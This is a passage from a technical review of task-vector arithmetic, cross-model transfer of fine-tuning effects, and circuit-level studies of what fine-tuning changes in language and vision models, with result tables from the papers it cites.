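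A third approach avoids this coordination by choosing which weights to train. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, point out that linearising a model makes the effects of task vectors add but doesn't confine each effect to its own task's inputs. They therefore choose weights whose gradients are small on every task. To check that one task's data can identify these weights, they used it to find the least sensitive 10% and deleted them. The models kept roughly their original accuracy on that task and on the others.

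Their method, TaLoS, trains only the least sensitive weights and freezes the rest. The trained weights have small individual effects, but together these are large enough to learn from. Weights with exactly zero effect on every input could not help with the new task, at least to first order. Iurada and colleagues report that TaLoS outperforms existing methods in both addition and subtraction. This suggests that task vectors can be made more compatible without knowing which other tasks they will be combined with, provided that pre-training has left many weights that individually have little effect on any of the tasks.

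### Provable conditions

The strongest theoretical results avoid the linear approximation but apply to a very small model. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* studies a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task is to decide whether a particular pattern or its opposite appears more often in the input. The correlation α between two tasks is the dot product of their patterns. It is positive for aligned tasks, zero for irrelevant ones and negative for contradictory ones.

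The edited model is θ_base + τ₁ + λτ₂. The authors prove that it does well on both tasks if α is at least zero and

λ ≥ 1 − α + β,

where β is a small constant, as long as λ is not too large. Irrelevant tasks therefore need nearly all of the second vector, while closely aligned tasks need little of it because the first vector has already done most of the work. For contradictory tasks, no value of λ succeeds on both.

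To test this, the researchers trained a small vision transformer to tell odd digits from even ones in coloured images. In the first task, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. They varied the link between colour and answer in the second task, then searched for the λ that best kept both abilities, or the λ that best removed only the second.

| Relation between tasks | Aim | Best λ | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
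|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Keep both | 1.4 | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| Irrelevant | Forget task 2 | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | Keep both | 0.2 | 95.6% | 92.5% |
| Aligned | Forget task 2 | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | Keep both | 0.6 | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Contradictory | Forget task 2 | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

The results for keeping both abilities match the theory well. The measured correlation for the aligned tasks was 0.89, so the formula gives a minimum λ slightly above 0.11. The best value was 0.2. No value of λ worked well for the contradictory tasks.

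The edited models seem to have classified the digits by colour and largely ignored their shape, which would explain the forgetting results more simply than the removal of a skill. Colour alone predicts the answer 95% of the time in the first task. The same colour rule is right 50% of the time in the irrelevant version of the second task, 90% in the aligned version and 5% in the contradictory version. The edited models scored within about a percentage point of these figures in every case.

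The theorem about forgetting is also weaker than it appears. For irrelevant tasks, it guarantees success at λ = 0 as well as at moderate negative values, and at λ = 0 the model has never learned the second task. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the harder case, in which subtraction removes an ability the base model already had.

A further theorem shows that some combination of known task vectors will solve a new task if the known tasks have patterns at right angles to each other and the new task's pattern overlaps with at least one of them. In the digit experiments, the best combination for a new colour scheme used λ₁ = 1.2 and λ₂ = −0.6 and scored 91.7%. The two original models scored 88.1% and 45.1%, and a model fine-tuned on the new task scored 92.2%. The theorem gives some theoretical support to task analogies, although the experiment used the new task's own test accuracy to find the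 coefficients.

The proofs start from random weights, which seems to conflict with the finding that task arithmetic fails without pre-training. The inputs probably explain the difference. In the theoretical model, the patterns that matter for unrelated tasks are already at right angles in the input, so training on one task barely affects the response to the other. Photographs of cars and handwritten digits are not so cleanly separated. A network has to learn features that tell them apart, and it can do this during pre-training, before any task vector exists.

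## Task vectors across different base models

A task vector is mostly specific to the base model it came from. Adding it to a different base model usually helps little or hurts performance, even when the two models share an architecture. The changes that fine-tuning makes to activations and outputs transfer better. Researchers have used these changes to edit models of different sizes, though the results still fall well short of full fine-tuning.

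### Permutation symmetry

One obstacle is that neurons have no natural order. Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and the output

f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x) + 5·max(0, −x).

Listing the input weights and then the output weights gives (2, −1, 3, 5). Swapping the two neurons changes every coordinate, giving (−1, 2, 5, 3), but the network still computes the same function.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the first neuron's input weight from 2 to 2.5, so that f(1) rises from 6 to 7.5. The task vector is (0.5, 0, 0, 0). Adding it to the swapped network gives (−0.5, 2, 5, 3), which leaves f(1) at 6 and cuts f(−1) from 5 to 2.5. Making the same change to f in the swapped network requires the vector (0, 0.5, 0, 0), which is at right angles to the original.

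In a larger network, a permutation matrix P describes the new order of a layer's neurons. Replacing the layer's weights W and biases b with PW and Pb, and the next layer's weights V with VPᵀ, leaves the network's function unchanged. Even a layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million possible orders, and nothing in training makes two separately trained base models end up with the same one.

### Whether fine-tuning can reorder neurons

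Task arithmetic on a single base model assumes that fine-tuning doesn't reorder the neurons. If it did, subtracting the base weights would compare unrelated neurons. *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) examines this assumption. It mainly studies pairs of models fine-tuned from one base on the same data, one of which is also trained to tolerate rounding its weights to 3 bits. It proves that, for almost all starting weights, the two models are not exact reordered copies of each other, and extends the result to ordinary task vectors.

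The proof assumes that permutations are the only exact symmetries that training preserves. A separate theorem supports this by showing that AdamW, a common training algorithm, breaks continuous linear symmetries, such as scaling one layer up and the next one down. The proof also assumes that the final weights are a piecewise analytic function of the starting weights, meaning one built from very smooth pieces, and that no permutation makes the two training procedures agree across a whole region of starting weights. For each permutation, the starting weights that produce an exact match then have zero total volume. Because there are only finitely many permutations, the same is true of all these starting weights combined.

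The theorem rules out only exact copies, so it doesn't exclude fine-tuning that swaps two neurons and also slightly changes some other weight. It also holds only for "almost every" starting point, so it may not hold for the particular base model someone is using.

The small size of most weight changes is better evidence against large-scale reordering of neurons. Swapping two unrelated neurons of equal length in a layer of n neurons changes the layer's input weights by 2/√n of their total length, which is 3.1% for 4,096 neurons. The weights of the medical and chat models that Tanwar and colleagues compared had changed by roughly 1 to 7%. Even if swaps accounted for all of a 7% change, there would be only about five in such a layer, so large-scale reordering is very unlikely.

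### Two versions of RoBERTa

Gueta and colleagues fine-tuned two separately trained base models, the original RoBERTa-base and another group's re-implementation of it, on the General datasets. The resulting models clustered by base model regardless of dataset, whereas models fine-tuned from a single base cluster by dataset. Because the results were comparable for both bases, the researchers concluded that each ability has many regions in weight space, and that fine-tuning from each base model can reach a distinct set of them.

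They suggest that the models clustered this way because fine-tuning moves the weights much less than pre-training does. That would explain clusters of raw weights but not of task vectors, and they don't specify what they subtracted in this test. If they subtracted each model's own base, permutation symmetry is a better explanation. Task vectors from different bases would be nearly at right angles, so even a slight similarity between vectors from the same base would group them.

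The conclusion that there are many such regions holds either way, since reordering the neurons of any good model produces an equally good model elsewhere in weight space. The test does not show whether the regions around two base models are reordered copies of each other. If they were, reordering a task vector would be enough to move it from one model to the other.

### Reordering the task vector

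Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth et al., 2022) reorders one network's neurons to match another's, aiming to maximize the dot product between the two networks' weights. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable, so the method solves one layer at a time and repeats until the order stops changing. It worked for simple feed-forward and convolutional networks.

Transformers are harder because their attention layers consist of separate heads. Treating all the heads as one layer can mix neurons from different heads, which changes what the network computes. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, avoid this with a method called TransFusion. It first matches whole heads by their singular values, which don't depend on the order of the neurons, and then matches neurons within each pair of heads. Applying the resulting reordering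 π to the task vector gives the edited model

θ_B + λπ(τ_A),

where A is the source model and B the target. The method needs no data, and one reordering works for every task vector that someone wants to move from A to B.

The test used two versions of CLIP ViT-B/16 with different pre-training data. The table gives the change in accuracy from the unedited target, in percentage points, with λ = 1.

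| Method | Satellite photos | Textures | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | −7.6 | −0.2 | −5.4 | −22.0 |
| Git Re-Basin | +1.0 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| TransFusion | +5.0 | +0.2 | +1.1 | +3.6 |

Reordering helped mainly by preventing harm. Plain addition also lowered the score on a control task by up to 16 points, while TransFusion lowered it by at most 0.5. But on satellite photographs, the target model started at 49% and the fine-tuned source model scored above 95%, so even the best result closed only about a tenth of the gap. Two models trained on different data may have learned partly different features, and no reordering can match a feature that one of them lacks. Rinaldi and colleagues expect that some extra data, or matching neurons by their activations, would recover most of the loss.

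### Filtering with the target's gradients

A second approach leaves the neurons in order and discards the parts of the task vector that don't suit the target. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, compute the gradient of the target's loss on a few labelled examples. Their method, GradFix, keeps an entry of the task vector only if it moves the weight in the direction that lowers this loss. With the task vector (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and the gradient (−1, −2, 4), only the first entry remains. To first order, adding the filtered vector changes the loss by

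−λ Σ |g_i||τ_i|,

where the sum covers the entries kept. This is never positive, so a small enough step should not make the target worse on those examples.

The next table gives average accuracy on five image tasks, with one labelled example per class, and five language tasks, with 50 per class. The language experiment moved vectors from one version of T5 to another that had also been trained to follow instructions.

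| Model | CLIP ViT-B/16 | T5-base |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited target | 54.4% | 43.5% |
| Plain addition | 54.8% | 42.1% |
| Target fine-tuned on the same few examples | 59.9% | 42.3% |
| GradFix | 64.5% | 58.5% |
| Target fine-tuned on all the data | 94.7% | 89.4% |

GradFix achieved about a quarter of the gain from full fine-tuning on images and a third on language. Plain addition looks harmless here because the researchers chose λ on validation data, which let them take a very small step.

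It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the source model. The guarantee about the loss applies to any vector, even random noise, because the filter removes every entry that points the wrong way. One variant for CLIP kept only the sizes of the source vector's entries and took all the signs from the target's gradients. It reached 64.2% accuracy, almost the same as GradFix. The direction of the edit therefore seems to come mainly from the target's labelled examples. Filtering a random vector in the same way would show whether the source vector contributes anything more.

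### Models of different sizes

If two models have different widths, their task vectors have different lengths and nobody can add one to the other model. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, get around this with activations. Their method, Theseus, gives both models the same inputs and finds, for each layer, the rotation that best lines up the source's activations with the target's. If T_in and T_out are the rotations for the layer's inputs and outputs, the new weight difference is

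ΔW_B = T_outᵀ ΔW_A T_in.

(The paper prints the transposes the other way round, which doesn't fit the matrix shapes it gives.)

Theseus moved task vectors for eight image tasks from ViT-B/16 to a wider version. With two batches of images for the alignment, the wider model's average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.6%, which is about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning it. Padding the source vector with zeros to match the wider model's size lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and adding a random vector raised it by 0.2. Theseus uses no labels or gradients from the target model, so its results are stronger evidence than GradFix's that a task vector contains something another model can use.

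Theseus works much less well when the models also have different numbers of layers. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, therefore stop trying to move the weights. Their method, Ariadne, pairs each block of layers in the target with a block at a similar relative depth in the source. It measures how fine-tuning changed the source block's activations on sample images and rotates this change into the target's coordinates, giving a matrix D. It then finds the change to one of the target block's weight matrices that best reproduces D, by minimising

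‖HΔW + 1βᵀ − D‖_F² + c‖ΔW‖_F²,

where H holds the inputs to that matrix, β is a change to its bias, 1 is a column of ones and c limits the size of the edit.

The comparison below shows average accuracy on eight image tasks with ten batches of images. It also includes BiCo, from *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026), which resembles Theseus but uses gradients to align the output side.

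| Model | ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14 to ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited target | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Theseus | 75.6% | 66.9% |
| BiCo | 77.0% | 68.1% |
| Ariadne | 84.5% | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuned target | 94.6% | 93.2% |

Ariadne achieved about half the gain from fine-tuning in both directions of transfer, but the gains were uneven across tasks. Transfer to the larger model raised accuracy by 23 points on house numbers but by only 0.2 points on scenes, where fine-tuning would have added 9.

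Ariadne never uses the source's task vector directly. It needs the fine-tuned source model to process images from the task, so it resembles distillation, where one model learns to imitate another. Its success suggests that models of different sizes can share much of the effect of fine-tuning, even when no useful way to match their weights is available.

### Platonic Task Arithmetic

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) describes fine-tuning entirely by its effect on outputs. The paper's Universal Task Descriptor, designed for CLIP and similar models, is a table with one row per image and one column per text prompt. Each entry is the image's similarity to the prompt after fine-tuning minus its similarity before. For example, if fine-tuning raises a satellite photograph's similarity to "river" from 0.20 to 0.30 and lowers its similarity to "highway" from 0.22 to 0.15, the photograph's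 row is (0.10, −0.07). The size of the table doesn't depend on the model, so descriptors from different architectures can be compared directly.

Park and Cho computed descriptors for six model families and eight tasks. Descriptors from different models tuned on the same task had an average cosine similarity of 0.473, compared with 0.227 for descriptors from one model tuned on different tasks. There were exceptions, such as two satellite datasets that had a cosine of 0.573 within a model, higher than the average for a single task across models. As with task vectors from different seeds, a cosine of 0.473 suggests that two descriptors share a little under half of their squared length.

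The name refers to Plato's cave, with each model's task vector as a shadow of one object that all the models share. The cosines are modest evidence for such an object, because the models' descriptors would agree to some extent just from having the same correct answers. The similarities in the table determine a model's answers, and every model tuned on a task learns to match the same images to the same class names.

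Adding two descriptors means adding the tables entry by entry, and negating one means reversing every sign. But different tasks use different images and prompts, so their tables don't line up. Park and Cho therefore convert each descriptor into an edit of the target model first. They use least squares to find a matrix A for which changing each image's embedding f, the list of numbers that represents it, to

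f + αAf

reproduces the descriptor as closely as possible. They then build this change into the model's last layer by replacing its weights W with (I + αA)W. To combine tasks they add the matrices, and to remove a task they subtract its matrix. The target needs the task's class names and about 30 unlabelled images per class.

In 3,360 tested combinations, a target model received two tasks from two other models. Accuracy on the two tasks rose from 61.0% to 79.1% and 72.6%. These gains were 80% and 74% of those from using the target's own descriptors. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 3.2 points. Subtracting a task learned by another model lowered accuracy on that task by 35.2 points and on ImageNet by 6.7 points. A random descriptor of the same size badly damaged the model's performance on every task, so the gains depend on what the descriptor contains.

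Park and Cho also ran the earlier methods on pairs of models with the same architecture. Averaged over both tasks, their method gained 18.3 points, GradFix 15.3, Theseus 0.3 and plain addition nothing. GradFix had the advantage of using labels. Theseus was at a disadvantage because they applied it at a quarter of full strength and outside the setting it was designed for.

The edits also improve answers for new images and prompts. Park and Cho combined descriptors for two satellite datasets and tested the model on a third, whose images and class names were not used in the edit. Average accuracy rose from 70.4% to 76.1%, and one of the two descriptors alone produced most of that gain.

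Transfer failed for car models and scenes, where even the target's own descriptors added no more than two points. Task analogies didn't carry over between models either. The method works only for models that compare their inputs with text, so it can't move a task vector between two ordinary language models.

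## What fine-tuning changes in a network's circuits

Fine-tuning often reuses circuits the base model already has, especially when that model can do part of the task. It can also add facts the base model lacked and change how existing parts connect. Studies differ on which of these is typical, largely because they chose different tasks and counted changes differently.

A circuit is a small set of network components, usually attention heads and MLPs, that together carry out a particular computation. Fine-tuning can't add a head, so every head in a tuned model was also in the base model. When researchers report a "new" head, they mean that an existing head's measured effect on a task has passed some threshold.

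### Patching activations and grafting weights

Researchers often use activation patching to test whether a component affects a model's answer. They run the model on two prompts, copy the component's activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Suppose one prompt describes a box with an apple in it and the other describes a box with a cup in it. If copying an attention head's output from the cup run into the apple run changes the answer from "apple" to "cup", that output carries information about the object.

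Weight grafting copies selected weights from the tuned model into the base model. In terms of the task vector τ, the result is

θ_graft = θ_base + γ ∘ τ,

where γ is a mask of ones and zeros and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. For the toy network whose weights moved from (0.50, −1.20, 0.30) to (0.52, −1.20, 0.27), grafting only the first weight gives (0.52, −1.20, 0.30). A graft is therefore a task vector with some of its entries deleted.

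Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that a patched activation carries the results of everything the network computed up to that point. Patching therefore can't distinguish a component that finds information from one that passes it on. Grafting changes what a component does with its input without overwriting the input.

### Grafting 0.01% of the weights

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 language tasks and looked for tiny grafts that would preserve each ability. For each task, they started with the weights that had changed most, then used 100 steps of gradient descent on the task's loss to decide which weights to add or drop.

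The final grafts contained fewer than 8,500 weights, or about 0.01% of the model's weights. With the larger training sets, each graft kept at least 95% of the tuned model's score. The average score fell from 92.0 for the tuned models to 91.3 for the grafts on single-sentence tasks, and from 84.3 to 80.9 on tasks that compare two sentences. The 95% figure slightly overstates how much the grafts kept, because the scores include what a model would get by guessing. On QNLI, where guessing gives about 50%, the graft scored 84.7% and the tuned model 88.0%, so the graft kept 96% of the score but 91% of the margin over guessing.

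On the two-sentence tasks, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy averaged 13.2 points after full fine-tuning but 3.6 with the graft. Many of the changes in the rest of the task vector seem to have made the model more confident without making it much more accurate.

Finding these weights required the task's data as well as the task vector. Grafts made from the same number of weights, chosen only by how much fine-tuning changed them, did much worse. The success of TIES-Merging with the largest 20% of entries is consistent with this, since that is about 2,000 times as many weights.

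Using labelled examples to choose 8,500 weights out of many millions is itself a form of training, so some of the performance may come from the choice itself. A successful graft shows that those weights are enough, but not that they are the only set that would work.

How well small grafts work also depends on the optimiser. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used plain stochastic gradient descent. When they used AdamW, which is more common, small grafts performed badly unless training also penalised the total movement of the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore spread an ability across more weights than their main results indicate.

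In a model trained on several tasks together, the grafts for different tasks had almost no weights in common, though those for similar tasks overlapped more. Copying the grafts for a few of the tasks into the base model gave it those abilities and related ones, but not the others.

### Where new facts go

A network uses the same weights at every position in a text, so a task vector can't show whether the model uses a newly learned fact when it reads a name or only when it is about to answer. Dynamic weight grafting can, because it uses the fine-tuned weights at some positions and the base weights at the rest.

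Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on 1,000 made-up film records, such as which actors appeared together in a film. They gave the models a sentence with one actor's name and checked whether the co-star was among the five most likely next tokens. When they used the tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer, accuracy nearly matched that of the fully tuned model. Accuracy was almost zero when they used the tuned weights everywhere except those two places.

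In some cases, using the tuned weights at only one of the two places was enough. If they are used only at the name, the network can add the new fact to its representation of the actor, and the base model's weights can read it out later. If they are used only at the last token, the tuned layers can retrieve the fact from a name that the base model processed. Nief and colleagues call the first mechanism enrichment and the second recall. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

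A language model trained on "A starred with B" often fails to learn that B starred with A. One group of researchers used this known weakness to find which parts of a model perform recall. They trained one model on each pair of actors in a single order and another on both orders. The one-order model learned the kind of question but not the reversed facts. They then replaced some of its weights at the last token with those of the two-order model. In Gemma and Llama 3, replacing the attention output matrices and the MLPs worked nearly as well as replacing all the attention and MLP weights. This suggests that the query, key and value matrices learn how to handle this type of question, while the output matrices and late MLPs supply the fact.

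The researchers invented the facts, so the base model had never learned them. Enrichment shows that the base model can still use such a fact once tuned weights have added it to the model's representation of a name, so new knowledge doesn't always require a new retrieval mechanism.

The pattern was weaker with real text. Nief and colleagues tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, along with rephrased versions. The two places together still nearly matched full fine-tuning, but each did less by itself. The experiments cover only facts that take a single step to look up, and the top-five scoring counts as correct some answers the model wouldn't give.

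### The entity-tracking circuit

Prakash and colleagues studied an ability that improved even though fine-tuning didn't target it. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and then asks what one box contains. Llama-7B answers correctly 66% of the time, compared with 82% for Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic.

The researchers found the base model's circuit with path patching, which measures how one component affects another along a particular connection. They kept 72 heads, counting a head once for each position in the text where it matters. They then replaced each remaining head's output with its average and tested the same 72 heads in all four models.

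| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | 72-head circuit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0 to 1%, so these heads matter in every model. However, the last column overstates how much of the improvement the circuit explains. A circuit that stayed at the base model's 66% would still keep 80% of Goat's accuracy. The circuit captured 7 of the 16 points that arithmetic tuning added in Goat, and 6 of the 16 in FLoat.

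The test also kept every MLP in place. The tuned models used their fine-tuned MLPs, so the results can't show whether fine-tuning changed how the MLPs handle the task.

The heads work mainly by tracking position. Some find the correct object's position in the list and pass it to the end of the prompt, where others use it to retrieve the object. Prakash and colleagues showed this by patching activations from a prompt that asked about its third box into a prompt that asked about its first, with different objects and boxes in each. The model then answered with the object in the patched prompt's own third box. The heads had carried over the position, since carrying over the object would have produced a word from the other prompt. The same groups of heads did the same jobs in the tuned models.

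The researchers then gave the base and tuned models the same prompt and copied activations from one model to the other. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object into Llama-7B raised its performance to that of the arithmetic models. The two models' internal representations must therefore still be compatible. But these heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs reflect all the tuned processing before them. The result shows that the improvement passes through these heads, but not that fine-tuning improved the heads themselves. Copying the heads' tuned weights into the base model would test that more directly.

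When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, compared with 72 in Llama. They conclude that fine-tuning adds components, which qualifies their claim that it enhances what already exists. But part of the difference in size comes from the search. Path patching gives no clear cut-off for which heads to include, and the researchers began with 200 candidate heads each for Goat and FLoat but 90 for Llama. Goat's circuit also contains only 54 of the heads in Llama's, so it is only loosely a superset.

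The additional heads may already have been able to do the task before fine-tuning. With only Goat's 175 heads active, the unedited Llama-7B rose from 66% to 77% with no change to its weights, which is 11 of the 16 points gained by fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the silenced heads had been interfering with the right answer. If so, fine-tuning could have produced part of the gain by reducing this interference. The arithmetic task vector would have shown which weights changed, but not how those changes relate to tracking which box holds the apple.

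### Wrappers around old abilities

Fine-tuning can also make an ability seem to disappear. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, argue that the original computation often survives, with a small extra computation, which they call a wrapper, applied to its output. If the original model computes f(x), the tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a simple function such as adding one.

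To test this, the researchers needed models whose abilities they knew exactly. In some experiments they used Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. In others they trained a small transformer on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs. In the main experiment, the model mostly learned to count a's during pre-training, and they then fine-tuned it to count b's. They varied how many of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more b than a, since the model could solve those by counting a's and adding one.

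When b-counting had been very rare in pre-training, the tuned model relied on this shortcut and failed on strings where it didn't hold. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and damaged its performance on the new task. Simple classifiers could still predict the number of a's from its activations. When pre-training had included plenty of b-counting, fine-tuning strengthened the model's ability to count b's instead, even if the shortcut worked on most of the fine-tuning strings.

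Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned models to count a's. Models that had practiced b-counting extensively before fine-tuning recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had only learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. Recovery was therefore fastest where fine-tuning had strengthened an existing ability, and the advantage over the comparison model was smaller in the clearest cases of a wrapper.

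These models are very different from ordinary language models. The researchers planted a shortcut that a small addition to the old computation could exploit, so it isn't surprising that the models learned a small addition. The result also depended on a low learning rate during fine-tuning. When the rate was a tenth of the pre-training rate rather than a hundredth, the old count was harder to read from the activations of models that had relied on the shortcut. Attention in the Tracr model shifted away from the a's only when the rate was higher and the shortcut was absent.

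A second set of experiments came closer to normal use. Jain and colleagues trained models to write short children's stories, then fine-tuned them not to include plot twists. Several methods barely worked, leaving twists in 31 to 69% of stories. One method reduced the share to 12%, the same as in a model pre-trained on stories without twists. They then trained both kinds of model to write twists. After 30 steps, twists appeared in 44 or 56% of stories from the models pre-trained on stories with twists, depending on the learning rate, and in 31% of stories from the other model. After 3,000 steps, the shares differed little.

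This matches the evidence that subtracting a task vector often suppresses answers without erasing them. It also means that fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose could accidentally remove a safety restriction, as Jain and colleagues warn. The length of a task vector would not reveal this risk, because a change that hides an ability could be as long as one that destroys it. The researchers had to delete neurons, read activations or retrain the model to tell whether an ability was hidden or destroyed.

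### Tasks the base model fails

The case for enhancement relies heavily on tasks the base model could already do fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose arithmetic tasks that the base model did badly. For example, full fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on sums with numbers up to 300 from 18.3% to 79.2%. The components in the circuits stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as fast as the components did. Wang and colleagues argue that this challenges the view that fine-tuning just adds a few components to an existing circuit.

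Some of that difference comes from the counting method. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does. If a component has ten connections and each has an independent 50% chance of dropping out, the chance of losing the component is less than 0.1%. Component overlap is also less informative when the base model fails at the task, because its circuit mostly reproduces wrong answers.

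Their stronger evidence comes from using the changes to guide training. They gave larger LoRA matrices to the five layers where connections had changed most and reached 82.7% on the same sums. When they gave the larger matrices to five random layers instead, with the same number of trainable weights, they reached 77.5%. The changed connections therefore seem to mark where the model has something to learn.

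*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can teach a two-layer network a feature absent from pre-training while keeping its earlier features intact. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the size of the input, whereas training from scratch requires more examples as the number of features rises.

Fine-tuning can change a model's circuits even for a task the model already does well. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B over ten passes through the fine-tuning data. The roles of attention matrices changed much more than those of MLP matrices, including on a task where the model started above 85% accuracy. In the medical Llama discussed earlier, however, MLPs held most of the weight change. This suggests that the size of a matrix's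 change is a poor guide to how much its role changes, although the models and training differ.

Chen and colleagues measure distance by adding up the absolute changes in each connection's effect on the output. Making every connection in a circuit stronger would count as a large shift, even if the model still used the same connections. Attention circuits also varied more between different samples of the same data, so part of their apparent movement could be noise. However, Chen and colleagues also report that fine-tuning replaced many important components, which strengthening alone can't explain. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) likewise finds that circuits from before fine-tuning match the tuned model's circuits less well than the paper's forecasts do.

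Claims about new reasoning heads have weaker support. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared maths models before and after training on worked solutions, and found many heads that were active only afterwards. About two-thirds of the base model's active heads remained active after distillation. However, they identified the base model's circuit from answers in its own style and the tuned model's circuit from long reasoning, so some heads would probably differ for that reason alone.

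The effects of switching off the new heads were also inconsistent. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on the 2024 AIME maths exam fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-weight version, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Switching off about ten new heads in another model brought most scores close to zero. Switching off heads used for trivia questions in the smaller distilled model did the same, so a collapse like this doesn't show that a head specialises in reasoning.

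Existing components can also learn to do the opposite of what they did before. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a model that completed sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1717 to the year 17" with a later year. Fine-tuning it for three passes over data with earlier years reversed this almost completely. Most of the heads in the circuit stopped contributing and no new ones joined, while the MLPs switched from favouring later years to favouring earlier ones. A list of the circuit's components would suggest reuse without showing this reversal.

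### Circuits that were already there

Recent studies of chat models provide stronger evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms, because they identify a mechanism before training and test it afterwards. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to follow a passage in the prompt when it contradicts the model's stored knowledge. On one benchmark, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the share of decisive answers that followed the passage from 58.6% to 96.4%.

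They ranked all 336 attention heads by how much switching each one off affected whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. At least seven of the starting model's top eight heads were also in the top eight of every tuned model they examined. None of the eight were in the top eight for a task that only required recalling facts. They had also found a direction in the starting model's activations, before any tuning, that separated answers based on the passage from answers based on memory. Adding this direction to the starting model's activations produced 35% of the gain from preference training.

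Subtracting the direction can't show that the gain from supervised training in particular lies along it. Training on conflicting passages raised the model's score by about 6 points, but subtracting the direction lowered a closely related score by 40 points more than subtracting a random direction did. The subtraction must therefore have suppressed much of the behaviour that existed before this training. The starting model had also already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the mechanism could have come from that fine-tuning rather than from pre-training.

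*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examined the pre-trained models to study why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example when a user writes "I think the answer is B." In three models, patching eight attention heads reversed 69 to 92% of these switches across four types of hint, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%.

They then did the reverse graft, copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into a chat model. The chat model gave in to hints about as often as before. The difference between the two models therefore wasn't in those weights, although the copied heads still received inputs from tuned layers.

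Much of the apparent difference came from the prompt format. Most of the base models could rarely answer questions in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. They often gave in to hints when the questions were in plain text. Fine-tuning a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, made it give in to hints in chat format at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. This effect looks much more like learning when to use an existing circuit than building a new one.

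Later reinforcement learning made the hints more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between models from before and after this stage, in the six layers just below the main heads that attend to the hinted answer. For hints like "I think the answer is B", this moved each model 61 to 73% of the way to the other's level of hint influence. Much of the change was therefore in the processing that feeds those heads, so studying only the heads' own weights would have missed it. The size of the weight change was informative, though, for the one comparison without an increase, which involved a 70-billion-weight model whose weights had moved 45 times less during reinforcement learning than those of the 8-billion-weight version.

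## Reading and steering learned traits through weight differences

Given the weights of a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, researchers can often identify the subject of the fine-tuning without seeing the training data. It is much harder to determine exactly how the model will behave or what will trigger that behavior. Most successes involve models trained on one narrow subject, which leaves stronger traces than ordinary chat training does.

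### Naming singular directions

One way to read a weight difference is to split it into singular directions and name each one. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) did this for CLIP's image encoder in *From Weights to Concepts*. CLIP represents images and text in a shared space, so researchers can compare a direction in the image encoder directly with words.

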